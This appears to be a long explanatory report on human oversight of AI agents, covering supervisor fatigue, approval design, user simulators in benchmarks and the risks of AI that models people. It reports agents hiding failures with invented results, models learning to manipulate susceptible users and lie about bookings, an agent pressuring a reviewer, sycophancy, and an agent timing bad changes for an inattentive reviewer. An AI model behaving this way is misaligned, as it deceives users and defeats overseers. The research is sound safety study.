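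Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse, because developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. A tired user is more likely to approve a plan that reads smoothly, so training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans. These make problems harder to notice, which makes the next round of approvals less informative. This can happen without any developer intending it. An agent might even learn which failures its users rarely look for.

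Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention declines, though the decline happened within a session, too fast for a loss of skill to explain it. A break might have reversed it. The evidence that skill declines is weaker and comes mostly from other uses of AI. In the study of endoscopists, detection rates fell after their clinics introduced AI, and early research found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows what happens to someone who supervises a coding agent for a year. The training loop is a plausible risk, but Mitchell and colleagues do not test it.

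The claim also combines two possible causes of skill loss, supervising an agent and no longer doing the work oneself. If the second matters more, programmers who keep writing some of their own code could supervise agents without losing much skill. Bainbridge similarly suggested that factory operators could take manual control for a short period in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, practise on a simulator.

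One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users only have to evaluate a search engine's results, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions while keeping track of an unfinished plan. Anthropic's February study gives the objection some support, because people changed how they supervised as they gained experience, but it does not show that they caught more mistakes.

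Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but note that an explanation can be wrong or make a user trust a bad answer. Better tools also cannot make up for a schedule that has one person approving actions all afternoon. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose changing both the software and how organisations arrange the work. The table lists some of their remedies and a likely difficulty with each.

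| Remedy | How it works | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | The supervisor records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation | People may stick to their first answer, as clinicians often did even when the AI was right |
| Batch review | The supervisor reviews a finished piece of work as one diff | It comes too late for actions that nobody can undo |
| Limits on autonomy | The agent needs approval only for actions outside agreed limits | Someone has to predict which actions matter |
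| Planted errors | Missing a known error leads to a break, a change of task or retraining | Managers may use the results to judge staff, and supervisors may come to distrust the system |
| Rotation and breaks | People take turns, so nobody supervises for too long | The next person has to work out what the agent has been doing |
| Unaided practice | Supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI | The work takes longer, and the benefit may not show for months |
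| Separate roles | The supervisor does not benefit from approving the work | A programmer working alone has nobody else to ask |

Mitchell and colleagues drew these remedies from earlier research and did not test them on people supervising agents. Planted errors are the most directly useful, because they measure whether a supervisor is paying attention. Anthropic's experiment was a one-off test of this kind. But Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. In the example of 200 prompts a day, one planted error a day would make fake dangers five times as common as real ones, and supervisors might learn to treat an alarming command as a drill.

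### Fewer decisions, better placed

Anthropic argues in its February study that people can supervise well without approving every action, as long as they can step in when it matters. It advises governments against requiring step-by-step approval, which it expects to slow people down without necessarily making them safer. Mitchell and colleagues support batch review and limits on autonomy, so they also want agents to ask for fewer approvals. They put more weight than Anthropic does on the supervisor's need to stay competent at the remaining decisions once a machine takes over the routine ones.

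A plan is a good point for a human to make a decision. One plan can replace dozens of prompts, and the programmer sees it before the agent has changed anything. The programmer is also well placed to judge whether the agent has understood what "faster" means for the login page. An automatic check can detect whether a command deletes files, but it cannot account for an unwritten preference for old phones. However, the agent may depart from the plan, and programmers who rely on the plan may not notice. Software could reduce this risk by stopping the agent whenever it is about to change something not in the plan.

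The next most important factor is whether anyone can undo the action. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without consulting the check, because developers can review those edits later and restore the old version. In Anthropic's February sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied to 200 actions a day, the programmer would face one or two irreversible actions. Spending five minutes on each would take five to ten minutes, compared with 50 minutes to read all 200 prompts for 15 seconds each. However, the 0.8% figure comes from Claude's own estimates, and a reversible mistake still does harm if nobody notices it in time.

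Limits set in advance do not depend on anyone paying attention. An agent without a password for the live database cannot delete it, however tired its supervisor is. Willison wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Auto mode also has some fixed limits. For instance, its designers intend it never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

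Limits on an agent also have to suit its work. Anthropic describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent from the rest of the computer, as safe but awkward to maintain because users have to configure each new capability. People loosen limits that get in the way, for example by adding broad permission rules to Claude Code's settings files. Auto mode now ignores the broadest of those rules while running.

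The person approving an action also needs information that does not come from the agent. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by inventing files or reporting results they could not support. To guard against a similar risk, Anthropic gives auto mode's check the user's messages and the agent's actions but withholds the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool output, the check caught fewer actions that went too far.

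A human approver usually sees the agent's explanation and may see little else. Anthropic now gives the check some facts from other sources, such as whether a command will discard unsaved work and whether the destination for some code is public or private. A prompt could show people the same kind of facts. Before an agent changes the database behind the login page, for example, the prompt could show how many records will change and when the last backup ran, both taken directly from the database. This would let people check the action without trusting the agent's account of it, though Anthropic's experiment did not test whether it would help them catch more.

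The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for problems, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but it does not require approval of every action. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. The EU has postponed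 the duty to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

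## Can simulated users stand in for people when these systems are tested?

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands needed more than a thousand paid testers. A developer who changes an agent every week cannot run a study that large each time, so most tests leave the person out. A typical coding benchmark gives the agent a complete description of a task, lets it work alone and then runs automatic checks on the code. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that machine learning researchers have mostly chosen such benchmarks over slow and expensive studies with people. These benchmarks do not test whether the agent can understand a vague request or whether its user can check the result.

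A user simulator is a language model that plays the user in a test. The simulator gets a goal and some facts, such as which item a customer wants to return and why, and the agent has to find these out in conversation. The agent may do well with the simulator but badly with people, which is also a weakness of the artificial partners that researchers use in games.

### What a test with a person in it should measure

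Wang and colleagues formally define several things that a benchmark without people does not measure. The three below apply to a single piece of work. A fourth, adaptability, is how much an agent's performance improves after repeated sessions.

**Specification** is how well the agent understands what the user wants. Wang and colleagues call this task alignment. If z_H is the task the user has in mind and z_C is the task as the agent understands it, the score is their similarity:

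G = sim(z_H, z_C).

Suppose the programmer with the slow login page has four requirements, including that the page must still work on old phones, and the agent's plan reflects three of them. If similarity is the share of requirements the plan reflects, G is 0.75.

**Verification** is how well the user can judge the agent's work. If s_H is the user's judgement of an output and y* is the correct judgement, the score is how often they agree on average:

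V = E[agreement(s_H, y*)].

Suppose the agent makes ten changes and three are faulty. A reviewer who approves all ten is right about seven, so V is 0.7. If a clearer summary helps the reviewer reject two of the faulty changes, V rises to 0.9, although the code is the same.

**Steerability** is how well the agent responds when the user steps in. Let τ′ be what the agent does after the intervention and τ* what the user meant it to do. Then

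S = E[sim(τ′, τ*)].

If the programmer says to leave the sign-in code alone and carry on with the images, an agent that does this scores close to 1. An agent that stops all work or keeps editing the sign-in code scores lower.

Each of the three scores depends on a person's intention, judgement or intervention, and a simulator can replace some of these more easily than others. A designer can write the intention into the simulator's instructions, so specification is the easiest to test this way. Verification is much harder, because s_H has to include human mistakes, such as those Anthropic's testers made. A simulator that reads every line with the same care would make an agent's work look easier to check than it is.

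### The same tasks with 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a well-known test in which an agent serves the customers of an airline or an online shop. The test normally uses a simulated customer and counts a task as a success if the company's database ends up in the expected state. The researchers had 451 people play the customer instead, with three conversations for each of 165 tasks, and ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

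To compare behaviour, they counted features such as the share of messages that contain a polite phrase. If M is the simulator's value for a feature and H is the human value, the similarity is twice the smaller value divided by the sum:

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's. Dividing twice the smaller rate by the sum of the two and multiplying by 100 gives a score of 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48, where equal rates would score 100. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7.

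The User-Sim Index averages six scores. Four cover behaviour: communication style, the amount of information given, clarification and reactions to errors. The fifth compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares the ratings the two groups gave the agent afterwards. The table shows the scores of the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1. The last column shows the scores from comparing people with one another, which are below 100 because people also differ.

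| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information given | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reactions to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

The index for DeepSeek-V3.1 is

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0.

The index weights all six scores equally, so it does not show which differences matter to an agent. For example, communication style includes how often the customer uses a dash, which is unlikely to affect whether a refund goes through.

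More capable models were not reliably better at playing a customer. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, but these results give little reason to assume they would close the gap between simulated and real users.

### How simulated customers make the job easier

The simulators were more cooperative than people and more similar to one another. They gave more details early on and seldom complained. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only those and later could not say which order it was, and the conversation took eight customer messages. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote polite full sentences and finished in three. In an airline task where the agent kept looking at the wrong booking, the person bluntly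 repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and moved on to another request.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Helpful customers can produce such a gap. Suppose an agent forgets to ask for a necessary fact in 20% of conversations. If customers volunteer the fact 90% of the time, the agent fails 2% of tasks because of the omission. If they volunteer it 40% of the time, it fails 12%. Its success rate differs by ten percentage points even though it forgets equally often in both cases.

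Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing one behaviour at a time, but other research supports it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that assistants did substantially worse with simulators trained on real conversations, which were more realistic. However, a lower score does not prove that a simulator is realistic. In the τ-bench study, the agent did worse with four specialised simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions.

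Simulators also rate agents more favorably than people do. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher by 55% of the length of the scale and its overall performance higher by 18%, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded.

The automatic score did not reliably match people's opinions either. People judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and judged it a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those scored as successes. Some of the people who judged a failed task successful may not have known that the agent had changed the wrong record. *GAUGE* (2026) similarly finds that approval in simulated-user tests is unrelated to whether the agent completed the task. Tests therefore need to report success and satisfaction separately.

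Asking a simulator to act more like a person did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

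The human data also has limits. The participants lived in the United States and were playing a role, with no real refund at stake. A language model screened the conversations and discarded those in which people played their role badly. This may have removed some of the confused or careless behaviour that real customers show, in which case the true gap could be larger. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that such studies compare simulators with role-players, and it uses real purchase outcomes instead.

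### The result depends on which model and which people

In the same benchmark's shop tasks, the choice of simulator alone changed an agent's success rate by almost nine percentage points. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that updated its simulator could therefore report progress even if its agent had not changed.

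Seshadri and colleagues then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had chosen the tasks so that the agent's success rate with simulated customers ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With American participants, the average was 45.2%. The averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent always failed with the simulator, its success rate with Americans was 30.8%. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, its success rate with Americans was only 39.0%. Across all difficulty levels, the two success rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points.

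Part of that difference comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. They ran each task five times with the simulator, and a task can fail all five runs by chance. Some tasks in the 0% group would probably have succeeded in a sixth run.

The simulator was also a better substitute for some people than for others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average difference from the simulator was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The gap in success between the groups remained significant after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. That gap was almost 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success rates in the three other countries did not differ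 significantly from one another or from those of young Americans.

The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of those with people, where the user was more often at fault. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might miss how often people misunderstand the agent or leave something out.

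### When a good score misses a bad simulator

A simulator can resemble people on average and still be useless for judging an agent's work. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulators to test which measures would detect them. They started from real sessions in which people and agents made things such as websites and videos. One faulty simulator approved broken work, another favoured a particular agent, and a third pursued a different goal from the original user's.

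The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten faults. It compares averages over many conversations, so a simulated user with the wrong goal but the usual writing style looks normal. Three other sets of measures detected five or six faults each, and all three missed the favouritism. The set that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues designed detected all ten, but they had also designed the faults. Their measures were much weaker at separating individual faulty conversations from sound ones. With a cut-off that let through 5% of the faulty conversations, their best measure kept only 10% of the sound simulated ones.

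Simulators without planted faults also made serious mistakes. In one session, the user wanted a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files for the logo and banner, while another delivered only prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results perfect. In another session, the real user had only described what was going wrong on the screen, but the simulated user told the agent which line of code to fix. By doing part of the agent's job, the simulated user makes a weak agent look competent.

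The researchers also used six simulators to rank nine agents and compared the rankings with one based on real users' reactions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of agents in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs (36 for nine agents). The best simulator scored 0.67, which means 30 pairs matched the users' order and 6 did not. The simulator with the highest combined score for realism and ranking reached only 0.44, with 26 pairs matching and 10 not.

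### What an assistant learns from its simulator

Developers also use simulators to train assistants, and errors in the simulated behaviour can affect how those assistants behave. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulators. One was an ordinary language model told to act as a user. Another was trained on real people's messages in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

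Then 283 people worked on writing tasks such as blog posts. At every turn, they saw two assistants' replies side by side and picked the better one.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing model, against untrained | 50.6% |
| Trained with the model of real users, against untrained | 58.1% |
| Trained with the model of real users, against trained with the role-playing model | 57.3% |

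The first result is no better than chance. Yet training with the role-playing model had raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when the same model was the test user. A developer who trained and tested with that simulator alone would have reported a 20-point improvement that people did not notice. Testing with the other simulator, the model of real users, exposed the problem. The assistant scored only 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the one trained with that model. Such cross-checks take little effort, and here they agreed with the study with people.

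Giving the role-playing model a variety of personalities helped, but not enough to match the model of real users. A larger role-playing model brought no significant gain, whereas a larger model of real users produced a better assistant. The benefit of modeling real users was greatest in creative writing. The study found no significant difference in mathematics or coding, so the benefit may not extend to coding agents.

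These results seem to conflict with the User-Sim Index, on which UserLM-8B, another simulator trained on WildChat, scored only 62.0. The tasks may explain this, since a simulator that is good at one may be poor at the other. A τ-bench customer has to remember an order, a reason and several conditions, while a WildChat user mainly has to write like a person.

Training simulated users on conversations from the same kind of work may make them more realistic. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 88,000 technical-support chats from a telecoms company. Sixteen volunteers compared pairs of conversations and rated those from the best small model almost as realistic as real ones. They rated conversations by GPT-4o mini, a general model given only instructions, the least realistic. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o mini as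 a customer simulator, because each model also played the support worker. When GPT-4o mini acted as the judge, it rated its own simulated customers more coherent than the real ones, so developers who rely on a model to choose their simulator may choose badly.

### Which claims simulators can support

The case for simulators is mainly practical. A developer can run thousands of conversations overnight, repeat them after every change and give each agent the same customer. Simulated users can also try things that would be unsafe with real ones, such as asking an untested agent to change a medical record. Despite their results, Zhou and colleagues recommend simulators for fast experiments and broad comparisons.

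Rankings from simulated users are easier to defend than success rates, because a simulator that raised every agent's score by the same amount would leave the order unchanged. But if a simulated user volunteers everything, an agent that is good at drawing out missing information gets no benefit from that skill and can rank lower than it would with real users. Agreement between several simulators makes a ranking more credible, though they may all be too helpful in the same way.

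| Claim | What simulated users can contribute | What people need to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks down when a customer changes an order halfway through | They can find the failure and reproduce it | How often real customers do this |
| Agent A is better than agent B | A provisional ranking, preferably from several simulators | A check on a smaller set of tasks |
| The agent completes 78% of customers' requests | A rough estimate that may be too high | The success rate |
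| Customers like using the agent | Very little, because simulators rate generously | Ratings from people who have used it |
| Reviewers can spot the agent's mistakes | Almost nothing | An experiment with known mistakes |
| The agent works equally well for different groups | Some warning signs | Results for each group |

The smaller check in the second row follows a proposal by Zhou and colleagues. People would do some easy and some hard tasks from every domain, and the developers would report whether the ranking and main conclusions held. Developers should also keep the conversations they use to improve a simulator separate from those they use to test it.

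### Records of real use

Records of people working with coding agents can show what simulators get wrong. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected real coding sessions and found that users pushed back in nearly half of turns, while agents asked for clarification in only about 3%. The most common request was to explain existing code, which few benchmarks test. Wang and colleagues point to Copilot Arena, which collects programmers' preferences between models inside their code editors. Its rankings differed substantially from those of standard benchmarks.

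Logged use has two main drawbacks as a test. A suggestion can be wrong even if the user accepted it, as the approval rates for permission prompts showed. A log also records only what one agent did and how the user responded. If a user wrote "undo that" after the agent saved its changes too early, the message would make no sense in a test of an agent that waited.

Several new benchmarks therefore combine recordings with simulation. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns recorded coding sessions into tasks for new agents and bases the simulated user's corrections on the original session. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) starts from existing benchmark tasks and adds a simulated user with one of three roles based on patterns in SWE-chat.

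*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) goes further by recording why the user said something. From each session, a set of models extracts what the user wanted, what would satisfy them and what led them to raise each request. The simulated user then objects to an early save only if the new agent saves early. Kim and colleagues tested this by replaying 89 sessions with two agents, one told to avoid whatever the original user had objected to and the other told to repeat it. With this simulator, the agent told to avoid the objections won 66.3% of the comparisons. With the three other simulators, it won at most 55.6%, which was not significantly above chance.

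The method also counts how much work the agent makes for its user. It multiplies the share of goals the agent met by

(n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1),

where n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. Suppose an agent meets 80% of the goals but needs nine further messages where the real user sent four. Its score is 0.8 × 5/10, or 0.4. The formula treats every message as a burden, so it also penalises an agent for asking a question that was worth the interruption.

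Sixteen developers read replays of their own sessions with three different agents, and 14 of them changed how they ranked the agents. That shows the replays were persuasive, but the study did not check whether the new rankings were better. In about half of the replays, the simulated user asked for work that the real user had never requested.

### Scoring the person and the AI together

Another option is to test a person and an AI together. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that testing AI alone steers developers towards replacing people, because an agent gets no credit for asking a good question or helping its user learn. They cite research in which making an AI as accurate as possible on its own reduced the value of the team, because people found the AI harder to predict. They would measure the team's results, the person's experience and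 learning, and how smoothly the two work together.

*CentaurEval* (2025) applies this idea to coding, with tasks on which AI alone succeeds close to 0% of the time. People solved 20% of its software development tasks without AI and 30% in the best arrangement with AI. This suggests that people and AI do better together than either does alone, but the tasks were chosen because AI could not do them alone, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary programming. Stronger models may also now be able to solve these tasks without help.

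The obvious objection to testing with real people is cost. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share test platforms and recruit participants through specialised companies, as drug trials do. They also propose three stages of testing, so that only a few systems need the most expensive test. Developers would first test the AI alone, then use simulated people to improve how it collaborates, and finally test it with real participants when it is close to release. They would use simulated people only for screening, because simulations probably underrepresent the tiredness, bias and variety of real users.

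The length of the final test also matters. Participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study took about 35 to 40 minutes to complete four tasks. A test that short could miss the kind of decline that Anthropic saw after 50 permission prompts, and would miss any loss of skill over months. If people will supervise an agent all day, at least some participants should work with it for a full day.

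## Does modelling people make AI systems more dangerous?

A simulated user that became tired and careless like a real one would make tests more realistic. But an agent that knew how people tire could learn when its reviewer stops reading, and time a bad change for that moment. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives several reasons to be cautious about advanced AI that models people, and urges researchers to work more on safe systems that don't use such models.

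### When approval stops being evidence

The main example is a very capable AI system that designs public transport for a new city. Its developers first run it on made-up city data, then on stranger made-up data. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and statistics. The developers must now decide whether to use the system for the real city.

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether developers can trust a good-looking design depends on whether the system that produced it models people. Developers can only judge whether a design looks good to them. A system without a model of what persuades them will mostly produce good-looking designs by producing good ones, but a system with such a model can also do it by hiding flaws they would otherwise notice.

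Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the reviewers, they approve 20% of the bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good is then

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

If the system knows what reviewers look for and they approve 80% of its bad designs, the probability that an approved design is good falls to 0.45 / 0.85, or about 0.53. The developers then learn almost nothing from an approval. Kumar and Garrabrant call the missing safeguard an independent audit, a check that does not depend on the information the system used to produce its work. They compare the problem to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject, so that a high mark no longer shows how much the student knows.

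Some of the problem remains even without human models. Developers who reject a flawed design change the system and try again, which favours versions whose flaws they miss. If a system produces only bad designs and each has a 20% chance of approval, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when people review a design and revise the system, whereas a system that optimises against a human model faces it far more often.

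### Errors, threats and manipulation

Their second argument concerns programming errors, such as a mistake that reverses the sign of a system's objective so that it tries to minimise what it should maximise. If the objective is about abstract puzzles, the result may be useless, but a system whose objective accurately describes what people care about will work against exactly those things. Outsiders could also threaten what people value in order to control a system that protects it. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the very worst outcomes depend on information about people, but they do not claim that human models make errors more common.

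They also argue that a system with a good psychological model of people could more easily hide its activity, get around security or manipulate its users. They describe modelling people as "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them.

Modelling people doesn't always make an AI system more dangerous. The danger depends on how much the model captures and what the system can do with it. One critic of the broader claim gives the example of a police analyst who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. The model captures something about people, but nobody would worry that it was close to planning a crime they couldn't solve.

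By 2021, Garrabrant put more weight on a different kind of closeness, between modelling a person to help them and modelling a person to manipulate them. People who inspect a system's internal reasoning might learn to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but he expected them to find it much harder to tell these two kinds of modelling apart. A rule against all reasoning about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a rule against manipulation alone.

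Kumar and Garrabrant add two smaller worries. A very detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer, in which case running or deleting it could be wrong. And because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might also produce internal parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human models raise this risk only slightly.

### What a system without human models would lose

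Kumar and Garrabrant concede that building systems without models of people has a serious drawback. People usually describe tasks vaguely, and a system that cannot model them needs someone else to make their requests exact. Even a system that could prove any theorem would not by itself bring about a future that people want. A system's tasks also give it information about people, since a transport system is for passengers and even a set of puzzles reflects the interests of whoever chose it. Imitating human thinking may also be the best way to do some jobs.

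Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2019 Overcooked study, thinks the drawback of avoiding human models is decisive in most circumstances. He argues that an AI system could do a vast number of things, so picking out what people want takes a lot of information. Each yes-or-no fact about their wishes can at best halve the possibilities. A login page that involves ten independent yes-or-no choices has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions. An agent that knows the programmer's answer to only six of the choices still has 16 versions to choose from. An agent that knows all ten answers has a good model of what this programmer wants, even if nobody calls it a human model.

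Kumar and Garrabrant list safety research that does not rely on human models, such as work on limiting a system's side effects, making it safe to interrupt, and containing it securely. Shah replies that most of these methods address only safety, and that a system using them would still have to learn about people to be useful. Developers who gave up human models would also fall behind those who kept them. Shah thinks avoiding human models could work only if developers coordinated very closely or one of them was far ahead.

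The two sides also disagree about oversight. If people reward an agent only for results, such as a proof checked by a program, the agent needs to learn little about them, but if they also judge how it reached the result, it has to learn what they consider good reasoning. Shah and Garrabrant agreed on this in 2021 but drew different conclusions. Shah was optimistic that people could oversee an agent's reasoning well enough to prevent much of the harm, and avoiding human models would mean giving up that oversight. Garrabrant was more pessimistic. He accepted that a system which learned to reason without human guidance might reason in ways nobody understood, but he wanted researchers to study both approaches because their risks are so different.

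An AI system built without models of people might not stay ignorant of them either. Shah points out that if the system were far more capable than any person and needed more resources to reach its goals, it would have a reason to learn about people and could do so quickly. Garrabrant agrees that systems without models of people could only be a temporary measure.

### What remains of the proposal

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training AI in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video. The leading models of 2026 have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so they know a great deal about people before their developers give them any particular job. The strict version of the proposal is no longer realistic for general assistants.

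Avoiding models of people still makes sense for specialised systems. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not need a model of what its users find convincing. Shah also supports steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, where success depends on influencing people.

Developers of general assistants can still control how much a model learns about the particular person it is working with and what it is rewarded for. Experiments on user feedback suggest that both matter.

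### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users who rated its replies, and training made highly rated replies more likely. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They used four kinds of conversation:

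- In therapy, the user wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage it.
- In booking, the booking tool failed but the user could not see that. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip.
- In advice, the user was unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
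- In politics, the model learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme the user's views were.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. Before training, the model had behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. In the therapy experiments, the researchers then made only some users susceptible. These users rated harmful encouragement highly, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others were independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and behave properly with everyone else. It could still do this when the descriptions did not say that the susceptible users were gullible.

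Such selective behaviour is hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no susceptible users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal it, because the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as it had before training.

These results support only part of the case against modelling people. The model had to recognise susceptible users to target them, so information about people made the harm more selective and harder to detect. But the harm came from the reward, since when every user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it without having to tell users apart.

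Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, reduced the harm only slightly but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead, which the second model was less likely to catch.

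The users were all simulated, and the researchers chose situations where they expected bad behaviour to be rewarded. They describe the advice setting as unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. The models were small by today's standards, although the effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial systems.

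### Does predicting people's thoughts make it worse?

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) came closer to testing a human model separately. They trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that would win over a simulated audience of 20 people. One method trained the models to copy the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other also trained them to predict what each audience member thought of the messages, which gave them a more explicit human model. The table shows how often a third model detected harmful content, averaged over the two trained models.

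| Harmful content | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 24.9% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.4% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Disinformation in posts | 4.7% | 5.3% | 5.2% |

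With either method, harmful content rose by about one percentage point on average across the five measures. Predicting the audience's thoughts made the messages slightly more persuasive on average, but hardly changed the amount of harm. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The largest relative increase, 189% more disinformation in one model's posts, was a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Disinformation fell in the other model's posts.

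This is weak evidence against the idea that a better model of people adds much danger once a system is already rewarded for approval. Neither method fully tests doing without human models, because both trained models had learned from human text and both methods used the audience's choices.

The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the sales pitches one model wrote after training to those it wrote before in 56% of 925 comparisons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studies people's decisions about public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how well they work. This matters because a better model of people could make a system's manipulation more effective without making the system more likely to attempt it. In 2026, the UK AI Security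 Institute's *Incident Report* described an agent that tried to pressure a human reviewer, who refused.

### A flattering model and a disputed experiment

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

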